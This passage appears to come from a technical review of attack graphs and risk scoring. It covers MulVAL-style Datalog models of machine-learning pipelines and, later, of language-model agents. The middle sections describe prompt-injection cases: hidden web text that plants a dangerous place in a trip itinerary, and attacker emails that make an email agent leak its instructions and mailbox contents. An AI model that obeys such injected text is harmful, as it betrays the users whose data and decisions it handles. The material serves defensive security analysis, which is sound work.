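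The impact values also barely reflect the experts' answers. Each kind of harm seems to count for a third, so tampering and denial of service together come to 0.66. The experts gave tampering a weight of 0.066 and denial of service 0.024. With those weights, adding denial of service to tampering would raise the impact by about 36% instead of doubling it.

It is also unclear how to score the poisoning rule's two conditions on the model, a transferability vulnerability and a poisoning vulnerability. Both are vulnerability facts, so an analyst who applies the formulas literally would give each a likelihood of 0.35 and get a risk of 0.035. The worked example applies the 0.35 only once, which is more sensible because the performance of the whole attack already reflects both conditions. But the value should then belong to the rule node, not to the facts.

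The likelihoods matter more than any of these slips. CVSS uses 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71 as multipliers in its severity formula, and they are not measured frequencies of successful attacks. Used as likelihoods, they make the easiest exploit only about twice as likely to work as the hardest. With the published impacts, the two paths tie when direct evasion has a likelihood of 0.30. In the earlier invented test of `scorer`, 18% of fraudulent payments got through, which would give direct evasion a score of 0.06 and make poisoning the more urgent problem. But a fraudster who makes ten such attempts has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once, which raises the score to 0.28 and restores the published order. The ranking therefore depends on how many attempts the analyst assumes, which the method does not specify.

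*FRAME* (2025), a later risk-assessment framework from Ben-Gurion University, is intended for system owners who know their systems but have no expertise in attacks on models. Its evaluation covers six applications, including an email security system, and reports strong agreement with experts. This is useful evidence that the tool can stand in for an expert, but it doesn't show that the expert's estimates are right. That would require records of real attack attempts, including failed ones.

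### One flaw counted twice

The formulas for AND and OR nodes treat their inputs as statistically independent. Attack graphs often violate this assumption because several routes can depend on the same flaw.

Suppose an attacker can reach a goal by two routes, both of which use the same flaw, and that flaw has a 0.5 chance of being exploitable. Everything else is certain. The OR formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, but the true probability is 0.5 because both routes succeed or fail together. With ten such routes, the formula gives 0.999, although the true probability is still 0.5.

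This can easily happen in the example deployment. Firewall 1 lets outsiders reach the web server on ports 80 and 443. If `httpd` listens on both, the engine records two remote exploits of the same flaw, each with a likelihood of 0.71, and the OR formula combines them into 0.92. The risk of the poisoning path rises from 0.10 to 0.13, although the second port gives the attacker nothing new.

Copies of a model have the same effect. The analyst entered `scorer` twice, once in the repository and once in the prediction service. If both copies have an evasion vulnerability fact, the evasion rule applies twice and the likelihood of direct evasion rises from 0.61 to 0.85. Describing the same system more thoroughly therefore raises its calculated risk.

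The correct calculation starts from the uncertain primitive facts. The deployment has four: the web server's flaw, the SQL injection, and the success of each of the two attacks on the model. Each can be true or false, which makes 16 cases. The analyst runs the engine on each case and adds up the probabilities of the cases where it derives the goal. A shared flaw does not distort the result, because it is either present or absent throughout a case. With 30 uncertain facts there are more than a billion cases, so the analyst would have to sample them at random and accept an approximate answer.

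A Bayesian network can often do the same calculation with less work. It is a graph of uncertain statements, each with a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. The flaw appears only once in the graph, and the inference algorithm accounts for everything that depends on that flaw. But a Bayesian network cannot contain cycles, which MulVAL's graphs can have. Wachter cites a 2019 survey of attack-graph analysis by Zeng and colleagues that covers Bayesian networks, Markov models and other methods.

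### Why the printed algorithm stalls on cycles

Bitton and colleagues compute the likelihoods with an algorithm that starts from the primitive facts. It repeatedly finds a node whose inputs all have values and calculates that node's likelihood. A graph without cycles always has such a node until every likelihood has been calculated.

MulVAL's rules create a cycle in the attack graph when control of a machine leads to write access and write access leads back to control. If this happens on the web server, `execCode(attacker, webServer, apache)` has two causes, the remote exploit and an overwritten program. The algorithm needs the likelihood of both causes to calculate the likelihood of `execCode`, but the likelihood of the second depends on write access, which depends on `execCode`. The algorithm never has the values it needs to calculate any node on the cycle, so it runs forever. It also never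 calculates values for access to the feature store or the poisoning attack, which come after the cycle.

(As printed, the algorithm would not finish on an acyclic graph either. A stray negation makes its inner loop run only when *no* node is ready. Since some node is always ready in an acyclic graph, the algorithm would never process one.)

The same cycle is harmless when the engine derives facts, because once `execCode` is true, a second reason for it changes nothing. But a likelihood can change with every additional cause, so one passed around the cycle could feed back and increase.

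Wang, Islam and colleagues, in *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric*, offer a good answer to this problem by interpreting each likelihood as a fraction of attackers. They still use products and inclusion-exclusion. An exploit's own score is the share of attackers who can and will carry it out once its preconditions hold. Its cumulative score is the share who reach the exploit and carry it out in the given network. An attacker who returns to a machine is still one attacker, so the calculation should count only the first arrival.

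Wang and colleagues distinguish three cases for cycles. If no attacker can enter a cycle from outside, everything on it scores zero. If attackers can enter at only one point, the analyst can delete the edge that leads back to that point. If they can enter at two points, neither solution works, because each entry point would require deleting a different edge. A general definition covers all three cases. To score a node, the analyst removes its outgoing edges and everything that then becomes unreachable, and calculates the score in the remaining graph.

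For the web server, this removes the overwritten program as a cause of `execCode` and leaves the correct value of 0.71. A case with two entries shows why the rule matters. Suppose attackers can break into machine A or machine B from outside, each with a probability of 0.5, and can move from either machine to the other with a probability of 0.5. The share that reaches A is the share that enters there directly combined with the share that comes through B:

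0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) − 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.625

An algorithm that kept updating the two machines' values until they stopped changing would arrive at 0.667. The extra 0.042 comes from counting attackers who start at A, move to B and return to A as new attackers. The reduced-graph method needs a separate graph for each node. Wang and colleagues say that calculating scores directly from the definition is often inefficient, and they propose heuristics to speed it up.

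Their interpretation also answers the complaint that a probability of attack has no clear meaning, because a company could at least try to estimate a fraction of attackers over some period. They argue that a yes-or-no analysis is not enough for a company that has to leave some flaws unpatched because of cost or availability and wants to know which configuration is better.

They don't solve the problem of shared flaws, because they assume that an attacker's ability to carry out one exploit is independent of the ability to carry out any other. They leave removing that assumption to future work. Their own interpretation makes the assumption hard to accept. In their example network, an attacker can reach a database server directly or through a file server. Either way, the attacker must trick the database server's file-transfer service into trusting another machine, which 80% of attackers can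 do, and then log in remotely, which 90% can do. A final exploit, which 10% can carry out, gives full control of the server.

Wang and colleagues treat the same technique on two routes as two independent events and calculate a probability of 0.087 for full control. But someone who knows how to use a technique on one route presumably knows how to use it on the other. If each attacker either has a skill or lacks it, the second route doesn't raise the probability, which is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.072. A Bayesian network could represent each skill as its own node, but somebody would have to estimate how common each skill is and how often the same attackers have several of them.

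## Attack graphs for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, calls a tool such as a web browser or an email account, reads the result and chooses again. In the example company's pipeline, an attacker who changed the stored data had to wait for the next training run before the model behaved differently. Prompt injection can make an agent act on an attacker's text during the same task in which it reads it.

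*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "instruction boundary collapse" for the failure to separate instructions from data. SQL injection exploits a similar failure in databases. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but language models have no equally dependable way to keep the two apart.

When a language-model agent has tools, it can act on text that it mistakes for an instruction. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) describes a research assistant that retrieves a malicious web page, which lets the attacker run any code on the user's machine. In a multi-agent system, such a page can also change which agent acts next.

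An attack graph for agents needs facts about what each agent can do and who can write the text it reads. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) sorts an agent's retrieval tools by who controls their content. In an email assistant, the contact list and drafts count as trusted, but incoming messages and attachments don't, because outsiders write them.

### ATAG's facts and the trip planner

Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, extended MulVAL to applications built from several agents. Their facts describe the agents, the links between them and the known weaknesses of the models they run on:

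| Predicate | What it states |
|---|---|
| `inputAgent(Agent)` | The agent receives the user's request |
| `outputAgent(Agent, Output)` | The agent delivers the final text or action |
| `hacl(A, B, DataType, Channel)` | Agent A passes data directly to agent B |
| `dataFlow(A, B, DataType, Channel)` | A's data reach B indirectly, for example through shared storage |
| `execCode(Agent, Tool)` | The agent has this tool |
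| `externalInteraction(Source, Destination, Service, DataType)` | An agent exchanges data with an outside service |
| `llmEngine(Agent, Model)` | The agent runs on this model |
| `vulExists(Model, Procedure, Technique, Impact, Severity)` | A known attack works on this model |
| `missingGuardrail(Agent, Guardrail)` | The agent lacks this protection, such as input sanitisation |

The first test case is a trip planner with three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The city-selection agent extracts the destination and dates from the user's request, the travel-research agent collects information from the web, and the itinerary agent writes the plan. An attacker adds an instruction to the request, directing the research agent to a particular website. Hidden text on that site praises a dangerous location as a restaurant, and the itinerary agent includes it in the plan.

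The preprint's facts give two of the agents more than one name, and an engine would treat each spelling as a different agent. With one name for each, the facts are:

```
inputAgent(citySelection).
outputAgent(itineraryGeneration, text).
hacl(citySelection, travelResearch, json, output2Input).
hacl(travelResearch, itineraryGeneration, json, output2Input).
externalInteraction(travelResearch, internet, website, text).
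llmEngine(citySelection, gpt4oMini).
llmEngine(travelResearch, gpt4oMini).
llmEngine(itineraryGeneration, gpt4oMini).
missingGuardrail(citySelection, inputSanitization).
vulExists(gpt4oMini, linkInjection, jailbreak, integrity, unrated).
vulExists(gpt4oMini, externalInteraction, jailbreak, integrity, unrated).
vulExists(gpt4oMini, contentRetrieval, contentCrafting, integrity, unrated).
```

Each step of the attack has its own rule. The one for the research agent, with the same shortened constants, is:

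```
vulnerableToExcessiveAgency(Agent) :-
    vulnerableToPromptInjection(Previous),
    hacl(Previous, Agent, _, _),
    vulExists(Model, externalInteraction, jailbreak, _, _),
    llmEngine(Agent, Model),
    externalInteraction(Agent, internet, _, _).
```

An underscore accepts any value. "Excessive agency" is an established name for an agent doing more than its task requires. The engine derives one fact in each round:

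| Round | New derived fact | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `vulnerableToPromptInjection(citySelection)` | It receives the request, doesn't sanitise it, and its model has the link-injection flaw |
| 2 | `vulnerableToExcessiveAgency(travelResearch)` | It takes data from the city-selection agent, contacts the internet, and its model has the external-interaction flaw |
| 3 | `vulnerableToMisinformation(itineraryGeneration)` | It takes data from the research agent, writes the final answer, and its model has the content-retrieval flaw |

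The graph has 18 nodes (twelve primitive facts, three rule nodes and three derived facts) and a single attack path, so removing any of the twelve primitive facts breaks that path.

Unlike MulVAL's own rules, these rules don't include a principal. They derive that an agent is vulnerable, not that an attacker has gained something, and no fact specifies who can write the user's request or the web page. Gandhi and colleagues also don't explain how an outsider could get an instruction into another person's request.

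### The email responder

The second application answers a user's email. An orchestrator agent delegates the work to four others: a fetcher retrieves messages, a categoriser sorts them, a prioritiser ranks them and a drafter writes and sends the replies.

The attacker only sends emails. An early one pressures the categoriser into adding its own confidential instructions to its output, and the drafter returns them in a reply. From these, the attacker learns how the application works and sends another email disguised as an urgent work task, which makes the drafter search the mailbox for confidential messages and return their senders, subjects and opening words.

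ATAG's graph for this case branches. It leads from the orchestrator through the fetcher to the categoriser, which has two weaknesses, and from there to two outcomes at the drafter: leaked instructions and leaked data. (The preprint's facts don't quite match its rules, so an engine given both as printed would stop at the orchestrator.)

The graph also has an odd starting point, because the attacker's text arrives by email but the rules require a prompt injection of the orchestrator, which receives the user's request. If the company sanitised those requests, the engine would no longer find the path, even though the fetcher would still be collecting the attacker's emails.

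### A database of attacks, and a score

Gandhi and colleagues found no public catalogue of language-model flaws comparable to the one for conventional software, so they started one. When they wrote the preprint, it had 44 records on 37 model versions, taken from three papers and their own attacks. On the project's page, *LLM Vulnerability Database Schema*, they invite other researchers to submit more.

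The combination of attack procedure, model version and technique identifies each record. The record also lists the tools and permissions involved, the kind of harm, a severity rating and the attack's success rate where the source reports one. For example, one record describes an attack that plants a malicious file in the document store of a model from the Llama 3 family. It gives a success rate of 64% and a severity of 4.0 out of 10.

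These rates come from particular test conditions, most of which the `vulExists` fact omits. For example, the project page's sample record describes a way of bypassing a model's safety training that succeeds about 95% of the time, but the attacker needs to see the probabilities the model assigns to its next words. Someone who plants text on a web page normally can't see them.

ATAG uses the success rates in two scores. The first rates a single agent:

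Risk(agent) = number of links × success rate

An agent's number of direct and indirect links is used as a proxy for impact, but it is a poor measure of harm. In the email responder's facts, the orchestrator and the categoriser have four links each, and the drafter has three. With equal success rates, the categoriser, which sorts messages, would therefore outrank the drafter, the only agent that can send them to an attacker. If the analyst counts only links that appear in the attack graph, as the preprint's wording suggests, all four agents in the graph tie at two links each.

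The other score rates an attack path. For each rule node, the method multiplies the inputs' scores together, then by the rule's own score. Where several rules lead to the same goal, the method uses the highest-scoring one. This avoids the double counting of shared flaws that inclusion-exclusion produced, but it ignores the extra chance of success that an independent second route gives the attacker.

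Suppose the trip planner's three attacks succeed 60%, 50% and 80% of the time and every rule scores 1. The path then scores 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24. Multiplying the rates assumes that the steps succeed independently, which is doubtful when all three agents run on the same model. If the attacks tend to succeed in the same runs, the true probability could be as high as 0.5, the lowest of the three rates. A more basic problem is that the database has no success rate for stealing the email responder's instructions, even though Gandhi and colleagues carried out that attack themselves.

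*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) applies probabilities to a recorded run instead. It turns the agent's actions into a Datalog program and gives the basic facts prior probabilities to determine how likely it is that sensitive information reached a third party. This method is better suited to investigating one run than to designing a new system.

### What the two cases test

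Gandhi and colleagues conclude that ATAG captured every vulnerability and attack path they had demonstrated, and they present this as validation of its accuracy, but they had written the rules for those attacks. Two of the email rules, `vulnerableToMaliciousMailFetch` and `vulnerableToStressfulManipulation`, each restate one step of the demonstration. An engine given a rule for every step of a known attack will reproduce that attack. The two graphs usefully show that Datalog can express attacks on agents, but they are not evidence that ATAG can find attacks nobody had thought of.

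Testing the rules would require fixing them first, applying them to a new application and comparing the derived paths with what an independent team of attackers finds. In the June 2026 version, Gandhi, Tayouri and colleagues report three applications instead of two, but the third strengthens the evidence only if the rules existed before anyone attacked that application.

The best reply is that an analyst can apply general facts and rules to systems their authors never saw, as MulVAL's users do with its rule for remote exploits. The two cases allow a small check by hand. Both applications run on GPT-4o-mini, so the flaws recorded for the trip planner's model should also be listed in the email responder's facts. Once they are added, the trip planner's rules imply that the fetcher and the drafter are open to excessive agency. Neither conclusion is in the published email graph, and the one about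 the drafter is plainly right, since the drafter searched the mailbox on the attacker's instructions.

The derivation stops here because the misinformation rule needs a direct `hacl` link into the drafter from an agent with excessive agency, and the only direct link into the drafter comes from the orchestrator. The rules therefore carry over, but they fit one layout so closely that they soon stop applying.

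Reuse also depends on predicate names. Soeiro and colleagues expect MulVAL extensions that only add predicates to work together. But ATAG's `hacl` and `vulExists` have the same names and numbers of arguments as MulVAL's own predicates and different meanings, so anyone who combines agent facts with network facts should rename them first. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) also builds on MulVAL and automates rule writing, but leaves measuring the rules' accuracy to future work.

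### Recorded flaws or the worst case

In ATAG's rules, an agent is vulnerable only if the database records a suitable flaw in its model. This can be called the recorded-flaw model. A worst-case model assumes instead that an attacker controls an agent whenever the agent reads text the attacker can write. Two illustrative rules are enough:

```
controls(P, Agent) :-
    malicious(P),
    canWrite(P, Source),
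    readsText(Agent, Source).

controls(P, Agent) :-
    controls(P, Previous),
    hacl(Previous, Agent, DataType, Channel).
```

`controls` means that the attacker can choose the agent's output and tool calls, within the agent's existing permissions. The second rule passes control along every direct link, and a matching rule for `dataFlow` would cover indirect links. Neither rule refers to a model or a guardrail.

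For the trip planner, suppose an attacker can publish web pages but can't alter the user's request:

```
malicious(attacker).
canWrite(attacker, webPages).
readsText(citySelection, userRequest).
readsText(travelResearch, webPages).
```

The engine derives control of the research agent in the first round and of the itinerary agent in the second. The city-selection agent stays out of reach because it reads only the request. The two models respond very differently to changes in the deployment:

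| Deployment | Recorded-flaw model | Worst-case model |
|---|---|---|
| As published | Path through all three agents | Attacker controls the research and itinerary agents |
| City-selection agent sanitises its input | No path | Same two agents |
| All agents move to a language model with no database records | No path | Same two agents |
| Research agent reads only sites the attacker can't edit | Path through all three agents | No agent |

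In both models of the published deployment, the itinerary is at risk, but the recorded-flaw path starts with a request that this attacker can't alter. Sanitising the request removes that path but leaves the real one, in which the research agent finds the malicious page through an ordinary search.

The row on changing the language model is the most worrying in practice. A newly released model has no records, so under the closed-world assumption the engine treats it as having no flaws. A company could make every attack path disappear from the graph by upgrading to an untested model.

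The restriction on websites causes the opposite error in the recorded-flaw model, which produces a false attack path. The research agent still contacts the internet, so ATAG's rule still applies, even though text from this attacker can no longer reach the agent.

A drawback of the worst-case model is that it treats language models that resist injection the same as those that don't. If every agent in a company reads email, the graph shows the attacker controlling all of them, so defenders can't use it to decide where to start. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar problem in program analysis. It compared ways of deciding whether untrusted input to a language model affects the model's output. Assuming that it always does gave an F1 score of 47.5%, where F1 combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of real flows found.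 If this method missed no real flows, as its design implies, only about 31% of its reports were correct.

Their own method, PRISM, reached 81.7% by examining whether the output repeats each input's words, paraphrases them, summarises them, reduces them to a signal such as a score out of five, or contains no trace of them. PRISM also separates prose from structured data and from code that a program will run.

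An analyst can borrow this idea by grading the links. Suppose `freeText` marks a link that can carry arbitrary text and `fixedChoice` marks one that can carry only an item from a list. Control then passes only along the former:

```
controls(P, Agent) :-
    controls(P, Previous),
    hacl(Previous, Agent, freeText, Channel).
```

If ordinary software forced the city-selection agent to return only a city from a list, an attacker who could write the request could still choose the destination but couldn't send the research agent to a website. The label has to describe the content rather than the file format. The trip planner's agents exchange JSON, a structured format, but a JSON field can hold a paragraph of instructions, and the email attack hid stolen text in a JSON field.

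An attacker can still cause harm when an agent can only choose from a fixed list. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that an untrusted email can determine whether an agent runs a tool even if none of the email's words appear in the tool's input. If the list contains "delete" and "keep", the attacker only has to get the agent to choose "delete". The analyst should therefore add influence over a choice as a weaker capability and check which actions depend on it.

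The worst-case model is better for finding paths because its main inputs are who can write a text and which agents read it, and a company can check both in its own system. Where available, success rates measured on the actual application can then help rank the paths.

### Reachability in a five-agent system

A practitioner's post from April 2026, *Datalog for Agent Security Analysis*, recommends much the same approach without MulVAL or a catalogue of flaws. It treats agents, tools and data stores as nodes and asks what can reach what. With the predicates and variables renamed, its two rules are:

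```
reaches(Start, End) :-
    link(Start, End).

reaches(Start, End) :-
    link(Start, Next),
    reaches(Next, End).
```

In the post's example, each of five agents can delegate to two others and is connected to three or four tools, and each tool uses one or two data stores. Starting from one agent, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 chains of up to three delegations. Multiplying by the number of tools per agent and stores per tool gives between 45 and 120 paths, somewhat fewer than the "well over a hundred" that the post claims. The engine derives `reaches` facts instead of listing these paths, and with about 20 nodes there can be at most 400 such facts.

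The worst-case rules are this query with a fixed starting point, the text an attacker can write. The post adds a variant for paths that avoid every check, renamed here in the same way:

```
reachesUnchecked(Start, End) :-
    link(Start, End),
    not checked(End).

reachesUnchecked(Start, End) :-
    link(Start, Next),
    not checked(Next),
    reachesUnchecked(Next, End).
```

Monotonicity normally rules out "not" in attack-graph rules, but "not" is safe here because the analyst enters the `checked` facts in advance and no rule changes them. However, the label applies to a whole node, so it can't describe an agent that asks for approval before sending an email but not before deleting a file. The analyst should therefore attach the check to the link between the agent and each tool.

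The post states that a derived path exists in the architecture but that an agent may never take it. Finding out whether an injection can make the agent take the path requires behavioural tests.

### Analyses that start from the agent's code

Several tools from 2026 address similar questions by analysing source code. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of each program's agents, prompts, tools, memory and approval steps. It reports a risky path when a prompt can influence an agent, the program allows that agent to reach a sensitive tool, and the agent supplies the tool's input. Because nobody can predict what the model will choose, the graph includes everything the program permits. *AgentFlow* found 4,357 risky paths in 238 of the 5,399 public projects it analysed.

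By that definition, a tool counts as reachable even if a person must approve every use. One of the paper's examples is an email tool with mandatory approval. The graph records the approval step, but the query still follows paths through it.

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026), a preprint, shows why it matters how a tool handles its input. Three agent tools can contain the same command that runs a program. One passes the agent's input to the command, another first overwrites the input with a constant, and the third accepts only inputs on an approved list. A search for dangerous commands would flag all three. Cui analysed 67 projects and found 23,866 sensitive operations, with evidence that an input could affect 41% of them. Of the 22 behaviours Cui reproduced, 20 had effective protection under the conditions tested, one was a confirmed vulnerability and one was awaiting disclosure. Twenty-two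 cases are too few to estimate how often a path cannot be exploited, but they are a good reason not to report every path as a vulnerability.

Agent skills, which are ready-made packages of instructions and code, can also be dangerous in combination even when each one passes inspection. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) looks for such combinations. One of its remedies is to block the smallest set of handoffs needed to separate a risky source from a risky action, much as removing one firewall rule broke the poisoning path.

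Queries that end at a sensitive tool would miss the harm in the trip planner, which comes from a traveller believing a sentence in an itinerary. In *Towards Securing AI Integrated Business Processes*, Engelberg, Shaked and colleagues instead start from what each business activity requires. In their recruitment example, choosing the best applications requires trustworthy responses, which an applicant can undermine by hiding instructions in a résumé. Their model would mark an agent as unsuitable to do that task alone and could suggest that a person share it. The framework is preliminary, and they have not yet automated the reasoning.

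## Where the facts and rules come from

An analyst can enter the facts by hand for a company with eight components. A company with hundreds of machines and dozens of models needs programs to collect the facts, and to collect them again whenever something changes. Rules change less often, but someone has to write them for each attack technique, using the same predicates as the facts.

### What scanners and pipeline records can supply

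*A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) sorts MulVAL's facts into vulnerabilities, infrastructure and security policy. Scanners such as Nessus, or a company's own scripts, can report known vulnerabilities and the infrastructure, which includes the network, services, accounts and installed software. Administrators define the policy.

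A scanner can find the database that holds the example company's training set, but not the model trained on it. The pipeline's records can often supply the missing information. If each training run logs its script, its input data and the model file it saved, a short program can turn one log entry into the `trainingData` fact and the `model` fact for the copy in the repository, both of which the analyst previously typed in.

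The entry doesn't mention the copy of `scorer` on the prediction service, because that copy appears only when the company deploys the model. The second `model` fact has to come from the deployment records. Other facts need other sources, and each source has its own weaknesses:

| Facts | Where to get them | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Services and known flaws | Vulnerability scanner | The scanner can't log in to a machine |
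| Permitted connections | Firewall configuration | A service may also demand a password |
| Who can read or write which data | Cloud roles and storage permissions | A job may run under an account with more access than its user has |
| Which jobs produce which data | Pipeline configuration and logs | People also run jobs by hand |
| Where each model file is | Model repository and deployment records | Someone may keep a copy elsewhere |
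| How often a model retrains | Job scheduler | Someone can start an extra run |
| How well an attack works on a model | Tests on that model | Another attack may work better |
| What attackers know, and who is malicious | Human judgement | No record can confirm the answer |

A cautious analyst takes facts from both a pipeline's configuration, which lists the jobs that should run, and the logs of jobs that did run, because either source may be incomplete. The configuration may omit a script that a data scientist used to train the current model, and last month's logs may not include a job that runs quarterly.

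The sources also use different names for the same component. A scanner may identify the feature store by its IP address, while the pipeline uses a database name and the cloud platform uses a resource number. The engine treats these as three different components unless the collecting program translates them into one name. If the program misses a name, the engine cannot find any path that depends on linking that name to the others.

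*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) counts experiment trackers, audit logs and lineage stores (records of where data came from) among the assets a company has to protect. An attacker who can edit these records could remove a job from both the log and the threat model, so the analyst should sometimes compare the records with what the machines are running.

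### Judging what attackers know

Reports of past attacks are a limited guide to what attackers know. Foundjem and colleagues examined 12 attacks from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems failed or people exploited them. They could identify how much the attacker knew about the model in only six attacks. The attacker had partial knowledge in four of these and full knowledge in two. They classify the other six as conventional attacks, such as a propaganda campaign that used bots and hijacked WhatsApp accounts, so knowledge of a model may not have mattered in those cases.

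An analyst can still narrow the question of what an attacker knows by checking what the company has made public. When Microsoft's security team staged an attack on one of the company's machine-learning services, it began by collecting Microsoft's publications on model architectures. Outsiders could do the same, so the analyst should assume that every attacker knows whatever such a search finds.

Access records help establish what insiders know. Foundjem and colleagues describe a hypothetical former contractor who has lost privileged access to the cloud account that hosts a text classifier. The contractor can still query the classifier through its public interface, and remembers roughly how it is built and which public text collection its training began with. Current permissions don't distinguish the contractor from any other member of the public, but old permissions and audit logs show the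 earlier access. People still remember what they read after losing access, so evidence that someone read a file can justify a fact about what they know now.

### Keeping the facts current

In Datalog, a new fact doesn't replace an old one. If an administrator blocks the web server's access to port 3306 and the program that collects facts only adds new ones, the old `hacl` fact remains and the engine derives a false path to the feature store. It is safer to rebuild all the facts from their sources before each analysis.

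A scanner that can't log in to a machine may report no flaws, as it would for a secure machine. The collecting program should therefore record when it last scanned each machine successfully.

Even the official identification numbers for known flaws can go out of date, because the catalogue's maintainers can reject or reclassify an entry. Foundjem and colleagues found 897 distinct numbers in discussions of machine-learning software on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and kept 834 after checking which were still valid.

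Facts that rest on judgement have no source that a program can query again, so each one needs a responsible person and a review date. For instance, an engineer's blog post about the fraud detector could change what attackers know about `scorer` without changing anything in the company's systems.

### Writing rules in a shared vocabulary

Researchers have written most of MulVAL's rules in separate papers. Tayouri and colleagues found 938 academic papers from 2005 to 2021 that mentioned MulVAL. Only 38 extended it, and 21 of those added rules for new attack procedures. Those 21 papers and the original MulVAL supplied 257 such rules. Three papers account for 167 of them, covering communication protocols, 3D printers and, in Bitton and colleagues' extension, machine learning.

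Tayouri and colleagues compared the rules with MITRE ATT&CK to estimate how much of real attackers' behaviour they cover. ATT&CK is a catalogue of techniques used against ordinary computer systems, and MITRE later modelled ATLAS on it. It groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate aim, and a technique that serves several tactics counts once under each.

| Tactic | Techniques | Techniques with MulVAL rules |
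|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 9 | 5 |
| Execution of code | 10 | 5 |
| Credential access | 14 | 7 |
| Discovery | 25 | 3 |
| Defence evasion | 37 | 3 |
| Command and control | 16 | 0 |
| All 14 tactics | 205 | 42 |

The rules cover about 20% of the techniques, but these tend to be the commonly used ones. ATT&CK records which criminal and state groups have used each technique, and the covered techniques account for 811 of the 2,390 records, or 34%.

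Tayouri and colleagues conclude that MulVAL "cannot be considered a reliable risk assessment tool yet". That is fair if a company expects it to find every attack, but the percentage of techniques covered is an imprecise measure. Sixteen of the uncovered techniques involve reconnaissance or preparing tools, much of which happens outside the company's network, where the analyst has few facts to enter. On the other hand, a technique counts as covered even if the rules represent only one of many ways to carry it out.

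The comparison leaves out Bitton and colleagues' rules because ATT&CK didn't include attacks on models. Measuring the coverage of those rules would require a similar comparison with ATLAS.

The survey's main difficulty was the lack of standard terms. `User` means an account on a machine in some papers and a person in others, and several papers define the same rule under different names. Even the survey's own examples use `vulExists` with three, four and five arguments. One three-argument version lists the machine, the flaw and the program, while another lists the machine, the program and the consequence. If a rule written for the second version were applied to a fact written in the first, it would treat the flaw's number as the name of a program. The rule would probably derive nothing, and the engine would give no error message.

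Anyone who publishes an extension should define every argument of every predicate. A program can then check that the rules use only those predicates, with the right number of arguments, but a person still has to check that the arguments mean the same thing.

Researchers tried to automate rule writing before large language models were widely available. The survey describes a 2017 tool by Jing and colleagues that extracted the information for a MulVAL rule from a published description of a software flaw, and a 2021 framework by Binyamini and colleagues that generated the rules automatically. This approach suits conventional exploits better than a rule such as the one for data lineage, which describes how a pipeline normally works rather than a catalogued flaw.

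### Language models and scanners on 54 web tasks

*Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (Stevanovic and Wachter, September 2026) reports a test in which language models helped write the rules and scanners supplied the facts. The study concerns web application security.

Stevanovic and Wachter used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o to write the rules in advance, in two layers. The upper layer has one rule for each ATT&CK technique. These rules are too abstract to apply directly to a scanner's findings, so the lower layer connects them to concrete evidence, such as a page that accepts user input. The language models had to reuse a vocabulary that people had reviewed, and could add a predicate only when strictly necessary. Stevanovic and Wachter also inspected the web rules by hand, because their system could not automatically check whether a rule was correct.

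Three scanners supplied facts. Nmap finds open ports and the services behind them, Trivy finds known flaws and configuration errors, and Semgrep searches source code for insecure patterns. MulVAL then derived the attack paths without further use of a language model.

The 54 tasks came from two hacking competitions where contestants had to exploit deliberately vulnerable applications to obtain hidden pieces of text. Each task's label listed the kinds of flaw its solution required, based on a manual reading of the source code and published solutions.

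| Measure | What it means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reachability | The graph has at least one path that ends in a compromised machine | 54 of 54 tasks |
| Mean vulnerability coverage | Average share of a task's required kinds of flaw that appear in at least one path | 53.7% |
| Full coverage | Every required kind of flaw appears | 28 of 54 tasks (51.9%) |
| Mean noise | Average share of a task's paths that involve none of the required kinds | 83.9% |
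| Time | Median time to scan the application and produce the paths, excluding the time to start it | 24.9 seconds |

The graphs included every required kind of flaw in 28 tasks, half of the required kinds in two tasks and none in 24, so average coverage was (28 + 2 × 0.5) / 54 = 53.7%. Coverage was almost always all or nothing because 50 tasks required only one kind. Of the four tasks that required two kinds, only one had full coverage.

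The perfect score for goal reachability is weak evidence that the graphs are correct. In 24 tasks, the graph reached the goal without any of the flaws that the solution requires. Since all 54 applications were vulnerable by design, a rule that derived a compromise from any open port could also have scored 100%. A better test would include a repaired copy of each application and check whether the paths through the repaired flaw disappear.

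Coverage is more informative but still lenient, because it only checks whether the right kind of flaw appears somewhere in a path. A graph could place the flaw on the wrong page of the application and still get full credit. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code that runs in another user's browser, was missing from the graphs most often, in six tasks.

In an average task, 83.9% of the paths are noise, meaning they are irrelevant to the known solution, so only about one path in six would help someone find it. A noise path might still describe a real flaw. The study didn't test whether the paths could be exploited, so the figure doesn't measure how many are false, and it may make the graphs look worse than they are.

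Stevanovic and Wachter list several possible causes of error. A scanner may miss the evidence, the conversion into predicates may lose it, the rules may not cover the flaw, or a rule may be too permissive. They didn't measure how much each cause contributed. A newer language model might write better rules, but they wouldn't help if no scanner had found the evidence.

MulVAL's reasoning took a median of 2.7 seconds, while scanning and producing the facts took 12.4 seconds. This is fast enough that a company could rebuild the graph after every change for systems of this size.

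None of the 54 tasks was a machine-learning pipeline, so the percentages can't be applied to one. The tasks didn't require the scanners to identify which data train which model, or anyone to estimate what an attacker knew about a model. A comparable test would need several pipelines with known attacks, repaired copies of those pipelines, and facts collected from their actual logs and permissions.

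### A threat graph mined from research articles

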